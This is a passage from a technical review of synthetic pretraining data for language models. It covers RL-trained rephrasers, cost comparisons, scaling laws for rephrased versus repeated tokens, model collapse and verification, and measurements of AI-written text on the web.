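A prompt can tell a generator to stick to its source, but the generator may not do so. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used reinforcement learning to train theirs. Their system, SynPro, starts with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter chat model, one for rephrasing pages and one for turning them into tasks such as questions and answers. Each output x earns the reward

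r(x) = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

A small model scores the quality of the writing. A paraphrase counts as faithful if it passes tests for similar meaning, similar structure and limited length. For reformatted pages, a separate small judge model checks whether the question and answer match the source.

Influence measures how useful the output would be to the model in training:

influence = L(x) − L′(x)

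L(x) is that model's current loss on the output, and L′(x) is its loss after a brief update on a reference set of instruction tasks. A positive value means that learning the reference tasks made the output easier to predict. For small updates the effect is roughly symmetrical, so training on the output should also help with the reference tasks. The researchers can therefore score each output by running the model on it twice, without a separate training step for each output.

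The main model trains until its loss on the reference set stops improving. The researchers then retrain the generators with the new influence scores, produce fresh text from the same pages, add it to the training data and continue. The process stopped helping after three rounds.

For a 400-million-parameter model with 0.8 billion tokens of real text, SynPro closed 79% of the accuracy gap between repeating that text and training on unlimited fresh text. The same prompts without reinforcement learning closed 39% of the gap, as did SynPro without the faithfulness reward.

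The untrained generator often fabricated content. The judge rated only 34.8% of its reformatted pages as faithful, compared with 96.1% after training. This comparison favors SynPro because the same judge had supplied the training reward. An independent check compared names in the output with those in the source. Recall was above 80% for 76% of the trained generator's outputs and 62% of the untrained generator's. These results are a reason for caution about small generators, which Niklaus and colleagues assessed mainly by the test scores of models trained on their output.

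### Agents that adjust difficulty

Synthetic tasks for reinforcement learning also have to be the right difficulty. If a model always succeeds or always fails, its scores don't show which attempts to learn from. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several models write and test each task. For questions about computer science, one model reads a research paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a marking scheme. A weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion each try the question three times, and a judge marks their answers.

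The system keeps a question only if the strong model averages at least 65%, the weak model scores below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise, a coordinating agent explains what went wrong and the writer tries again. Accepted questions took 6.59 rounds on average. The question was too easy in 80% of failed rounds. The system produced 2,800 accepted questions from over 10,000 papers, and 1,300 of them passed a final quality check.

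Legal questions from a single prompt, by contrast, were too hard for the weak model, which averaged only 15.9% and scored zero on many attempts. The loop made the questions easier, raising the average to 28.3%. In both subjects, training the weak model on the adjusted questions worked better than training it on the same number from a single prompt. This much work per question makes sense for a few thousand tasks, but would be far too expensive for pretraining text.

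### Training on text that isn't language

Some synthetic data needs no generator model. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on sequences from a simple program before ordinary pretraining. One such program produces interleaved pairs of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the sequence.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, using a warm-up of 500 steps of about 2 million tokens each. On one data mix, a 3-billion-parameter model with the warm-up scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, while a model without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The warm-up therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens and used about 1% of the pretraining compute. The saving is a rough estimate because it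 comes from comparing checkpoints 21 billion tokens apart.

The gain was smaller at 7 billion parameters, and there was no gain at 3 billion parameters on the Olmo 3 data mix. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that brackets did not consistently improve models' grammar, although earlier researchers thought brackets taught something like grammar. The models did get better at retrieving information from earlier in a passage. Sequences from a cellular automaton, which also require looking back to a specific position, worked about as well as brackets. A task that only required removing repeated symbols lowered scores by 7.2 points.

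### What generation costs

Niklaus and colleagues used their results to build FinePhrase, an open dataset in which SmolLM2 rewrote FineWeb pages in the four new formats. They compared its cost with the reported costs of other datasets, all in hours on Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 2.5 million |
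| SYNTH | A fine-tuned model | 80 billion | 4,000 | 20 million |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | About 352,000 | About 1.1 million |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | About 14,700 | About 33.1 million |

At $2 per GPU-hour, FinePhrase would cost about $29,000 and REWIRE about $700,000. Models trained on FinePhrase's tables scored 17.18, compared with 13.49 for those trained on REWIRE's dataset. *RePro* (2025), an earlier paper by Yu and Xiong, similarly reports that its small rephraser processed 72 billion tokens up to 87.2 times faster than REWIRE's method.

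By the same rules as for filtering, the compute that a generator with g parameters needs to write S tokens, as a share of training compute, is

2gS / (6ND) = gS / (3ND)

In Tramel's example, a 12-billion-parameter generator writes 1.9 trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model that trains on 6.3 trillion. By this formula, generation takes about 15% as much compute as training.

If the generator writes half the corpus, S is D/2 and the share is g/(6N). For a trained model with 100 billion parameters, that is 0.3% with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and 12% with a 70-billion-parameter one. As with filtering, the share falls as the trained model grows if the generator stays the same size. For small models, generation can take more compute than training. Kim and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter generator to rewrite each page 32 times, which took over eight times as many FLOPs as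 training their 300-million-parameter model once on the resulting text.

FLOPs understate the cost, because generation uses chips inefficiently. In training, a chip can process all the tokens in a passage at once. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. The speeds reported for FinePhrase and REWIRE allow a rough estimate of the difference for the same 100-billion-parameter model:

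| | FinePhrase's generator | REWIRE's generator |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per GPU | 9,200 | 316 |
| FLOPs per second per GPU | 3.1 × 10^13 | 4.4 × 10^13 |
| Share of peak speed | 3% | 4% |
| Generation compute as a share of training compute | 0.3% | 12% |
| Generation GPU time as a share of training GPU time | About 4% | About 100% |

This estimate assumes an H100's peak speed is 10^15 FLOPs per second and training runs at 40% of it. The FLOP counts include only the tokens written, although the measured hours also cover reading the source pages. Under these assumptions, generation's share of GPU time is roughly ten times its share of FLOPs. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, writing half the corpus would take about as long as training the model. If training ran at 20% of peak, about what Yu and Xiong's small runs achieved, generation's share of GPU time would be about five times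 its share of FLOPs.

Yu and Xiong measured the shares directly for SynPro, including the cost of training the generators:

| Model trained | Training the generators | Generating text | Pretraining | Share spent on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 26 GPU-hours | 33 GPU-hours | 162 GPU-hours | 26.7% |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 29 GPU-hours | 89 GPU-hours | 496 GPU-hours | 19.2% |

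These shares are fairly low because the model trains on each batch of synthetic text many times. For the smaller model, producing synthetic text from 0.8 billion real tokens took 10.9 GPU-hours, four times as long as one pretraining pass over the same number of tokens.

Prices should fall as chips improve, but forecasts may be too optimistic. Tramel estimates that running a 3-billion-parameter generator on an H100 costs $14 to $35 per billion tokens, at a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour. At the same rental price, FinePhrase's measured speed implies a cost of $76 to $91 per billion tokens, even though its generator was smaller.

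Money spent on generating text could instead pay for more training. *RePro* compared these two uses with a 1-billion-parameter model, giving the baseline enough extra training on the best real text to match the total compute. The model trained with rephrased text still did better. This advantage may vary with model size and the supply of real text.

### How much synthetic text recent models use

Synthetic text makes up a large part of several training corpora. According to Tramel, it supplied about 40% of the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024), drawn from roughly 400 billion generated tokens. It makes up about 30% of Nemotron-CC. For Qwen3, Tramel gives the amount only as "trillions". DatologyAI says the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported using or benefiting from rephrased text, but gives no amounts.

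More than half of Olmo 3's midtraining mix was synthetic, but that synthetic text made up only about 1% of all the text used in its base training.

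## How much synthetic tokens are worth as models grow

Whether adding synthetic text is worthwhile depends on what the developer would otherwise train on. A developer with plenty of fresh web text needs to know whether a rephrased token improves a model more than a new web token does, while one who has run out needs to compare it with a repeated token. Research on the first question doesn't answer the second, although papers often cite it as if it did.

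### Rephrased text in place of fresh text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, studied the first question by training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rewrite Common Crawl pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers, and to write textbook chapters from keywords. They mixed each kind of synthetic text with ordinary Common Crawl pages and measured the trained models' loss on 15 other collections of English text.

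Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. But at larger data budgets, a mix of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. In a finer search with about 400 models, the best share of rephrased text settled near 30%. Synthetic textbooks were less useful. Their best share was often under 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but it generally stayed below the best share for rephrased text.

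The 5- to 10-fold figure is partly due to a weak baseline, because the web pages had not been filtered for quality. Judging by the results of Mizrahi and colleagues, better filtering alone might have saved a similar amount of training.

Kang and colleagues also fitted curves to results from models of up to 3 billion parameters and extrapolated them to 400 billion, keeping the training text at 50 billion tokens. In the extrapolation, larger models tolerated synthetic text less well. Purely rephrased text fell behind web text, and a mix with 67% rephrased text became slightly worse than one with 33%. The 33% mix still beat web text alone.

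### A test with 22 billion parameters

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, used a stronger baseline and a much larger model. Their web text came from the already filtered FineWeb-Edu, and their synthetic text from FinePhrase, the dataset of SmolLM2's rewrites. They also counted the compute spent on rewriting:

C = 6ND + 4·N_r·R·D

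N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R is the share of the D training tokens that are rewrites. The rewriter uses about 2N_r FLOPs per token to read the source page and another 2N_r per token to write the new version.

From smaller runs, they predicted that the best share of rewrites would rise from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to 32% at 10^22. It rises because a rewriter of fixed size takes up less of a larger budget. To check this, they trained four models with 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each. The losses here are in bits per byte, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable:

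| Share of rewrites | Average loss on 16 sources | Loss on C4 web pages | Loss on program code | Accuracy on question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 0.827 | 1.106 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.828 | 0.694 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.833 | 0.680 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.874 | 0.698 | 59.4% |

The 32% mix had the lowest average loss, within 1.1% of the forecast, but accuracy on question-answering tests barely changed. About a third of the mix's advantage over web text came from lower loss on program code, and it had no advantage on C4's web pages. FineWeb-Edu has almost no code, while SmolLM2's own training text had plenty. The rewrites also contain little code, but they have many more lists, tables and headings than FineWeb-Edu, which may help with any text that isn't plain prose.

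The formula that Roberts and colleagues fitted reflects this. In the classic scaling law, the loss of an ideal predictor, E, is a constant. They let it depend on the share of rewrites:

E(R) = E_0 − λ_n·ln(1 − (1 − ρ_n)R) − λ_s·ln(ρ_s + (1 − ρ_s)R)

Here λ_n is the share of the test text that web pages cover better than rewrites do, and ρ_n is how well the rewrites cover that part compared with web pages. λ_s and ρ_s are the same quantities for the part that rewrites cover better. The first logarithm measures the increase in loss from giving up web text, and the second measures the decrease from adding rewrites. With the fitted constants, going from no rewrites to 33% raises the loss by 0.009 bits per byte through the first term and lowers it by 0.092 through the second. A 10% share gives about nine-tenths of the net gain. This is consistent with rewrites mostly supplying kinds of text that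 the corpus lacks, since a model needs only a modest amount of each.

In this formula, rewrites lower the loss by the same amount at every scale, and the measured gains stayed nearly constant over a 3,333-fold range of compute. But Ardalani and colleagues found that rewriting changes the exponents, so its benefit depends on scale. Even if the reduction in loss is constant, matching it takes more extra training in a larger run, because the loss curve flattens. Roberts and colleagues estimate that at 10^22 FLOPs, a model trained only on web text would need 5 times as many tokens to match the best mix. Another of their fits gives 12 times, with a 95% interval of 6 to 45, so the multiplier is very uncertain.

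Rewriting helped much less when the web text was better. In small runs that used DCLM instead of FineWeb-Edu, the best share of rewrites was about 8%, and the gain was 0.006 bits per byte, compared with a gain of 0.08 for FineWeb-Edu. Rephrasing will therefore probably help a developer with a broad, well-filtered corpus less than published speedups suggest, including DatologyAI's for BeyondWeb.

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic text without mixing in web text. Their system, SynthLLM, turns web pages into maths training data, using a generator that had 123 billion parameters, according to Roberts and colleagues. They used the output to continue training models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that already had ordinary pretraining. The loss fell predictably with more synthetic tokens, following a scaling law with an extra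 constant for what the model already knew, but the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Larger models reached that plateau with fewer tokens. These results do not show whether synthetic maths data is better than the same amount of human-written maths.

### A scaling law for repeated and paraphrased tokens

Once fresh text has run out, the alternative to a paraphrase is another pass over the same pages. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin and colleagues (a different team from SynthLLM's) measured both options against fresh text. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples from Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 corpus. They then added either repeated passes or up to 16 paraphrases of each document, written by SmolLM2. Their law is

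L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D now counts only fresh tokens, and D′ counts derived tokens, which are repeats or paraphrases of the fresh ones. The factor η is what a derived token is worth as a fraction of a fresh one, so if η is 0.5, two derived tokens help as much as one fresh token. The other symbols mean the same as in the classic law.

η falls as the developer adds more derived text:

η = (R*/r)·(1 − e^(−r/R*)), where r = D′/D

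The ratio r is the amount of derived text relative to the fresh text, so four epochs correspond to r = 3. When r is small, η is close to 1. As r grows, the total value of the derived text, ηD′, approaches a ceiling of R* times D. R* is thus the most that endless repetition or paraphrasing could add, measured in copies of the original corpus. (It has nothing to do with R, the share of rewrites in the formula from Roberts and colleagues.) The ceiling depends on the model and the data:

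R* = K·(D/N)^ρ·N^σ

K sets the overall level, ρ describes how the ceiling changes with fresh tokens per parameter, and σ describes how it changes with model size when tokens per parameter stay the same. Qin and colleagues estimated these constants separately for each method:

| | ln K | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 10.93 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| Paraphrasing | 30.50 | −1.52 | −1.30 |

Take a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens. For repetition,

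ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln(6 × 10^8) ≈ 1.38

so R* is about 4. Repeating the text forever could add the equivalent of at most 48 billion fresh tokens. Three extra passes give an η of about 0.70, which makes those 36 billion repeated tokens worth about 25 billion fresh ones. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Model | Fresh tokens | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrasing |
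|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 4.0 (48 billion tokens) | 0.7 (9 billion tokens) |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 1.5 (204 billion tokens) | 0.03 (4 billion tokens) |

If the second row is right, paraphrasing all 140 billion tokens any number of times would help no more than adding 4 billion tokens of new text. But that row is an extrapolation, because a model with 7 billion parameters is nearly 12 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

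The law also changes the usual four-epoch rule for repeating data. That rule comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which treated the ceiling as a constant, but Qin and colleagues found that a constant fits their runs clearly worse. They extrapolate that four epochs is right only for models of about 3 billion parameters at around 20 tokens per parameter. Smaller models can use more epochs, and larger ones should use fewer.

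To test how well the law extrapolates, Qin and colleagues fitted it to only their 14- and 30-million-parameter models and predicted the results for models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8% of the loss. For a loss of 3, that is about 0.24, which is larger than many of the gains from rephrasing that researchers are trying to measure. Some of the law's constants also depend on which runs the fit includes. Dropping the 15 worst-fitting runs out of 356 moved σ for repetition from −0.63 to −0.41 but hardly changed σ for paraphrasing.

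### Gains from rephrasing a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues, who joined many rewrites of a page into one long "megadoc", found that larger models gained more from synthetic text. They assumed that training compute is unlimited and only text is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes the same approach and models the best loss a model can reach given its size and the number of unique tokens it trains on.

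With unlimited compute, the fair baseline is the best result that any amount of repetition can give. Kim and colleagues therefore tuned the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay for a 300-million-parameter model with 200 million tokens of web text, and reached a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of each page brought it down to 3.41. To express this as a saving in data, they used an earlier scaling law in which the loss with unlimited compute is 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23. The ratio of the amounts of real text needed for the two losses is

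((3.55 − 1.89)/(3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47

which matches their 1.48 apart from rounding. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose by 5%, and by 9% with the best kind of megadoc.

Synthetic text also let the models train longer before they overfitted. The best run with ordinary rewrites used 16 epochs of the real text, and the best runs with megadocs used 32. When Kim and colleagues trained megadocs with the best settings for ordinary rewrites, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

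They then repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 200 million tokens. Ordinary rewrites and both kinds of megadoc each lowered loss by at least 0.06 more than they had for the smaller model. The researchers tried fewer settings at this size and argue that fuller tuning would probably widen the gap, but this follows only if the larger model's baseline was already well tuned.

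The student may simply be absorbing knowledge from a stronger generator, in this case Llama 3.1 8B. As evidence against this, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Kotha and colleagues (2025) in which the same Llama model trained on 1.3 million tokens of articles and then answered questions about them. Repeating the articles improved its accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites improved it by 16.6%. However, the model had already learned far more than those articles in its original training, so this doesn't show that a model can do the same with a corpus it is learning from scratch.

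Roberts and colleagues came closer to testing that. They took 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model's rewriter was the same size as the model and was trained only on those 5 billion tokens and 7 million tokens of example rewrites from a stronger model. Generating a rewritten token and training on it took two-thirds more compute than training on a repeated token, and they counted the extra compute.

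Mixes with rewrites reached a lower loss than repeated text at every model size. With compute equal to 24 epochs, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on repeated text reached a loss of 1.241 bits per byte before it overfitted and finished at 1.512. With the best mix, 71% of it rewrites, the loss was about 1.16. On question-answering tests, however, repetition was best up to six epochs for the largest model and at nearly every budget for the smallest. Larger models may gain more from rewrites, but they also trained on rewrites from larger rewriters, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

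Yu and Xiong studied models with only about a tenth of the text that the classic rule calls for, a shortage they expect leading developers to face soon. Rephrasing the text with simple prompts worked better than repeating it, and SynPro's trained generators doubled the gain. The value of a rephrased token therefore depends heavily on how well the generator rewrites, so a scaling law fitted to SmolLM2's paraphrases may not hold for better ones.

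### Why the results seem to conflict

Qin and colleagues found that paraphrasing loses value as models grow, and Kim and colleagues found that it gains value. Much of this conflict disappears once tokens per parameter are taken into account. The formula for the ceiling can also be written as

R* = K·D^ρ·N^(σ − ρ)

If a developer doubles both the model and the fresh text, D/N stays the same and the ceiling for paraphrasing falls steeply, as N^(−1.30). If the developer enlarges the model without adding text, as Kim and colleagues did, the ceiling rises slowly, as N^(0.22). Growing from 300 million to 1.5 billion parameters would raise it by about 40%. The ceiling for repetition would hardly move, because its exponent is 0.01. The direction of the change therefore matches their result, although 0.22 is a small difference between two uncertain exponents.

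The law's predictions for the other experiments show how much the supply of fresh text matters:

| Experiment | Parameters | Fresh tokens per parameter | Predicted ceiling for repetition | Predicted ceiling for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 0.67 | 22 | 310 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 0.13 | 22 | 440 |
| Yu and Xiong | 400 million | 2 | 12 | 40 |
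| Roberts and colleagues | 550 million | 9.1 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Roberts and colleagues | 3 billion | 1.7 | 5.9 | 3.9 |

Ceilings in the hundreds shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody has trained on enough paraphrases to reach them. The law correctly predicts that paraphrasing beats repetition in the first three rows, but in the last two it predicts the opposite of what Roberts and colleagues found, so tokens per parameter can't be the only factor.

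Generator strength could explain some of the rest. Qin and colleagues used one generator throughout, which was over 100 times larger than their smallest model but less than 3 times larger than their biggest. Paraphrases might therefore have lost value because the gap between generator and student shrank, rather than because the student grew. The same-size rewriters in the experiment by Roberts and colleagues are evidence against this explanation, as is another of their tests, in which a 1-billion-parameter model learned from a 3-billion-parameter model's rewrites. In the best mixes, the stronger rewriter closed at most 22% of the gap between the two sizes of student.

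Differences in tuning seem at least as important. Qin and colleagues trained for a single pass over the original pages and their paraphrases together, so each extra paraphrase reduced the original pages' share of the mix. Kim and colleagues adjusted that share for each experiment and repeated the original pages as well. They warn that without both steps, more synthetic text won't reliably help, because the model sees too little real text and adapts to the generator's style. The law may therefore underestimate what a well-tuned mix can do. The experiment by Roberts and colleagues may instead underestimate the value of repetition. They scaled their training settings from one small reference model and did not retune them for each number of epochs, and repetition stopped helping after three. Stronger weight decay might have kept it useful for longer.

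Qin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both measured loss on unseen pages from the original corpus, so the choice of metric can't explain why their results conflict. It does affect the comparison with Roberts and colleagues, whose average includes code and social media. They present their 22-billion-parameter run as evidence against the projection that paraphrasing stops helping beyond 7 billion parameters. However, that model had unlimited fresh text and gained nothing on C4's web pages, so the run provides little evidence about what paraphrases are worth once fresh text has run out. The law caps η at 1, so it can't represent a rewrite that is more useful than a fresh page, such as one that supplies a format missing from the corpus.

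### An experiment that could decide it

These experiments leave open how much paraphrasing adds for a model of several billion parameters with a normal supply of text, because none of them limited a model that large to a fixed corpus of 20 tokens per parameter or more. Many developers now train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, and the law predicts even lower ceilings at those ratios.

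A direct test would train three 7-billion-parameter models on the same 140 billion fresh tokens. One would then get a second pass over that text, one would get 140 billion tokens of paraphrases, and one would get 140 billion more fresh tokens. The law predicts these improvements over a single pass:

| Added text | Worth in fresh tokens | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh text | 140 billion | 0.061 |
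| Second pass | 101 billion | 0.050 |
| Paraphrases | 4 billion | 0.003 |

Each run would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs, slightly more than the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues. The researchers would need to tune the weight decay and the share of paraphrases separately for each run, and report benchmark scores as well as loss on the original kind of text. They should also repeat the paraphrasing run with a generator as large as the student, since a poor result with SmolLM2 alone could be due to the generator. If well-tuned paraphrases helped almost as much as the second pass, the law's extrapolation would be wrong. If they barely helped with either generator, developers of larger models would do better to repeat their text and use rephrasing mainly for formats and subjects that their corpus lacks.

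## What generated text passes on from the model that wrote it

Generated text tends to leave out whatever the model that wrote it rarely produces. Another model trained on the text can also pick up that model's preferences, even when no reader would find them there.

### How rare outcomes disappear

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents, has it write 1,000 new ones, trains the next model only on those, and keeps going. Assume that every model learns the frequencies in its training set perfectly. If one of the original documents is about a rare topic, the first model writes about that topic with a probability of 0.001. The chance that the topic never comes up in 1,000 new documents is

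(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

In that case, the next model never sees the topic, and neither does any later one. If the topic survives, it might now have one document or three, and the next round starts from that new frequency. These are the approximate chances that a topic has disappeared:

| Original documents on the topic | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
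| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

Each topic's share stays the same on average, but a topic that drops to zero never returns, so eventually only one topic remains. A topic with only one document has about a 37% chance of being lost in the first round, even in a bigger corpus.

Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when successive generations of models are trained on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which models lose rare cases, from a late one, in which their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. The main cause is finite sampling. Models also make errors because they can't represent the data exactly or because the training method is imperfect, and each generation learns from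 the errors of the last.

### The original experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on that output. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Over nine generations with no real text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance declined only slightly.

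Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the collapse because it looks for the most probable continuation and so avoids unusual ones.

### Keeping the real data

Developers don't usually throw away their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. They pretrained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. Loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept everything. (OpenAI models had written TinyStories, so even the "real"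 data was synthetic.)

They also analysed a simple linear model. If each generation trains only on the latest synthetic batch, every round adds the same amount of error. If it trains on all the data so far, round i adds at most 1/i² as much as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... stays below 1.65. In a third case, the synthetic dataset grows each round but contains no real data, and round i adds 1/i. This gives the following errors, as multiples of the first model's:

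| Training data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 |
| Growing synthetic dataset, no real data | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Real data and all synthetic batches | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 |

The middle row still grows without limit, though slowly. This agrees with *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025), which proves that repeated training needs a growing dataset to avoid collapse and that, for unbiased estimates, the dataset must grow faster than linearly.

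Researchers disagree about collapse partly because it has no widely accepted formal definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count any bounded error as avoiding collapse, even if the model stays worse than one trained on real data. The theoretical guarantees also depend on assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that models which keep all their data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

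### A fixed share of generated text

Even if error stays bounded, it may stop falling as developers add data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a linear model trained once on a mix of real and synthetic examples. When examples are plentiful, its error on real data is about

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of input features, n is the number of training examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the scaling curve flattens if the synthetic share stays fixed.

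The paper's best-known claim is that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to cause this. This is true in the model, but the added error is proportional to the square of the share. With σ² and c² both equal to 1, a 1% share adds an error of only 0.0001, which equals the first term at 10,000 examples per feature. A 30% share adds 0.09, which equals the first term at about 11 examples per feature.

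Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data broadly, as any training data that follows a different distribution from the test data, so spam written by people would qualify. Whether generated text does harm in practice therefore depends on whether it matches the intended use less closely than the human text it replaces.

Researchers tested the effect of synthetic text on a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Even moderate amounts slowed the fall in loss, and the researchers expected the loss to level off eventually. With purely synthetic text, deeper models did better on fewer than 10 billion tokens but worse on more than 30 billion.

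### Tests at larger scale

Kang and colleagues used much larger models, and their experiments are a better test of a single generation. They found no sign of collapse with rephrased text. They also estimated the loss that each dataset would reach with unlimited data and model size. It was lowest for a mix with one-third Wikipedia-style rephrasing and highest for web text alone. A simple reading of *Strong Model Collapse* would predict the opposite. But the mix may have resembled the test sources more closely than their unfiltered web text did.

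Kang and colleagues say their results for synthetic textbooks largely fit the predictions of model collapse. A corpus with two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text alone, but one with a third did better after about 20 billion tokens. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained only on the synthetic textbooks and articles in Cosmopedia scored 10.33, compared with 13.54 for those trained on Nemotron-CC's rephrased pages.

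Rephrasing reduces the risk because the topics come from the source pages instead of the generator's memory. A rare topic stays in the corpus if the generator rewrites the page about it faithfully. Rewriting can still lose some detail and variety, which may be why Roberts and colleagues' largest model was worse at predicting ordinary web pages when it trained only on rewrites. Developers who mix rephrased pages with the originals, as most do, are therefore far from the conditions that cause severe collapse. Tramel makes the same point about the first collapse experiment, in which each generation's text replaced the last. But Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, so their results don't rule out slower losses over many.

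### Checking generated text

Developers rarely use generated text without checking it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting good outputs can prevent collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of an imperfect checker, or verifier.

In one linear model of training on filtered synthetic data, a verifier accepts a generated answer if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction. Each new model trains only on accepted answers, and over many rounds the models converge on the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and the verifier's estimate is centred on 9. A model that starts at 6 ends up at 9, which cuts its error from 4 to 1. A model that starts at 9.5 also ends up at 9, which doubles its error. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the models converge, but they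 still converge on 9.

Yi and colleagues tested verification on an image model that started with 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on verified outputs, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without verification, they degraded badly. The model could improve because the verifier added information that the first model lacked.

The best verifiers have little bias. For example, a program can run synthetic code to check that it works, and a judge can compare a rephrased page with its source. Open-ended writing is harder to verify because the judge may give higher scores to text in its own style. A verifier that accepts or rejects texts one at a time also can't restore a topic that the generator never writes about. Yi and colleagues cite an analysis in which repeated selection by a reward score left only the highest-scoring kinds of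 output and so reduced diversity.

### AI-written text on the web

Developers who use only web pages still train on some generated text. For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. About 10% of the pages in the latest snapshot showed strong signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew found such signs in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release.

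The share varies greatly by type of site. These half-yearly averages come from Pew Research Center:

| Period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 1.09% | 0.83% | 0.57% | 0.41% |
| First half of 2024 | 3.76% | 2.00% | 1.70% | 1.42% |
| First half of 2026 | 9.35% | 4.59% | 1.03% | 0.76% |

The 2021 figures roughly indicate the false-alarm rate, since little AI writing was online before ChatGPT. The later figures include pages that people wrote and AI heavily edited.

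An earlier count by the company Graphite found a higher share of AI-generated text among new articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported that Graphite checked 65,000 web addresses and found that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, with the two roughly equal since. Graphite used a different detector and counted only articles. Both results are far below Europol's 2022 estimate that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026.

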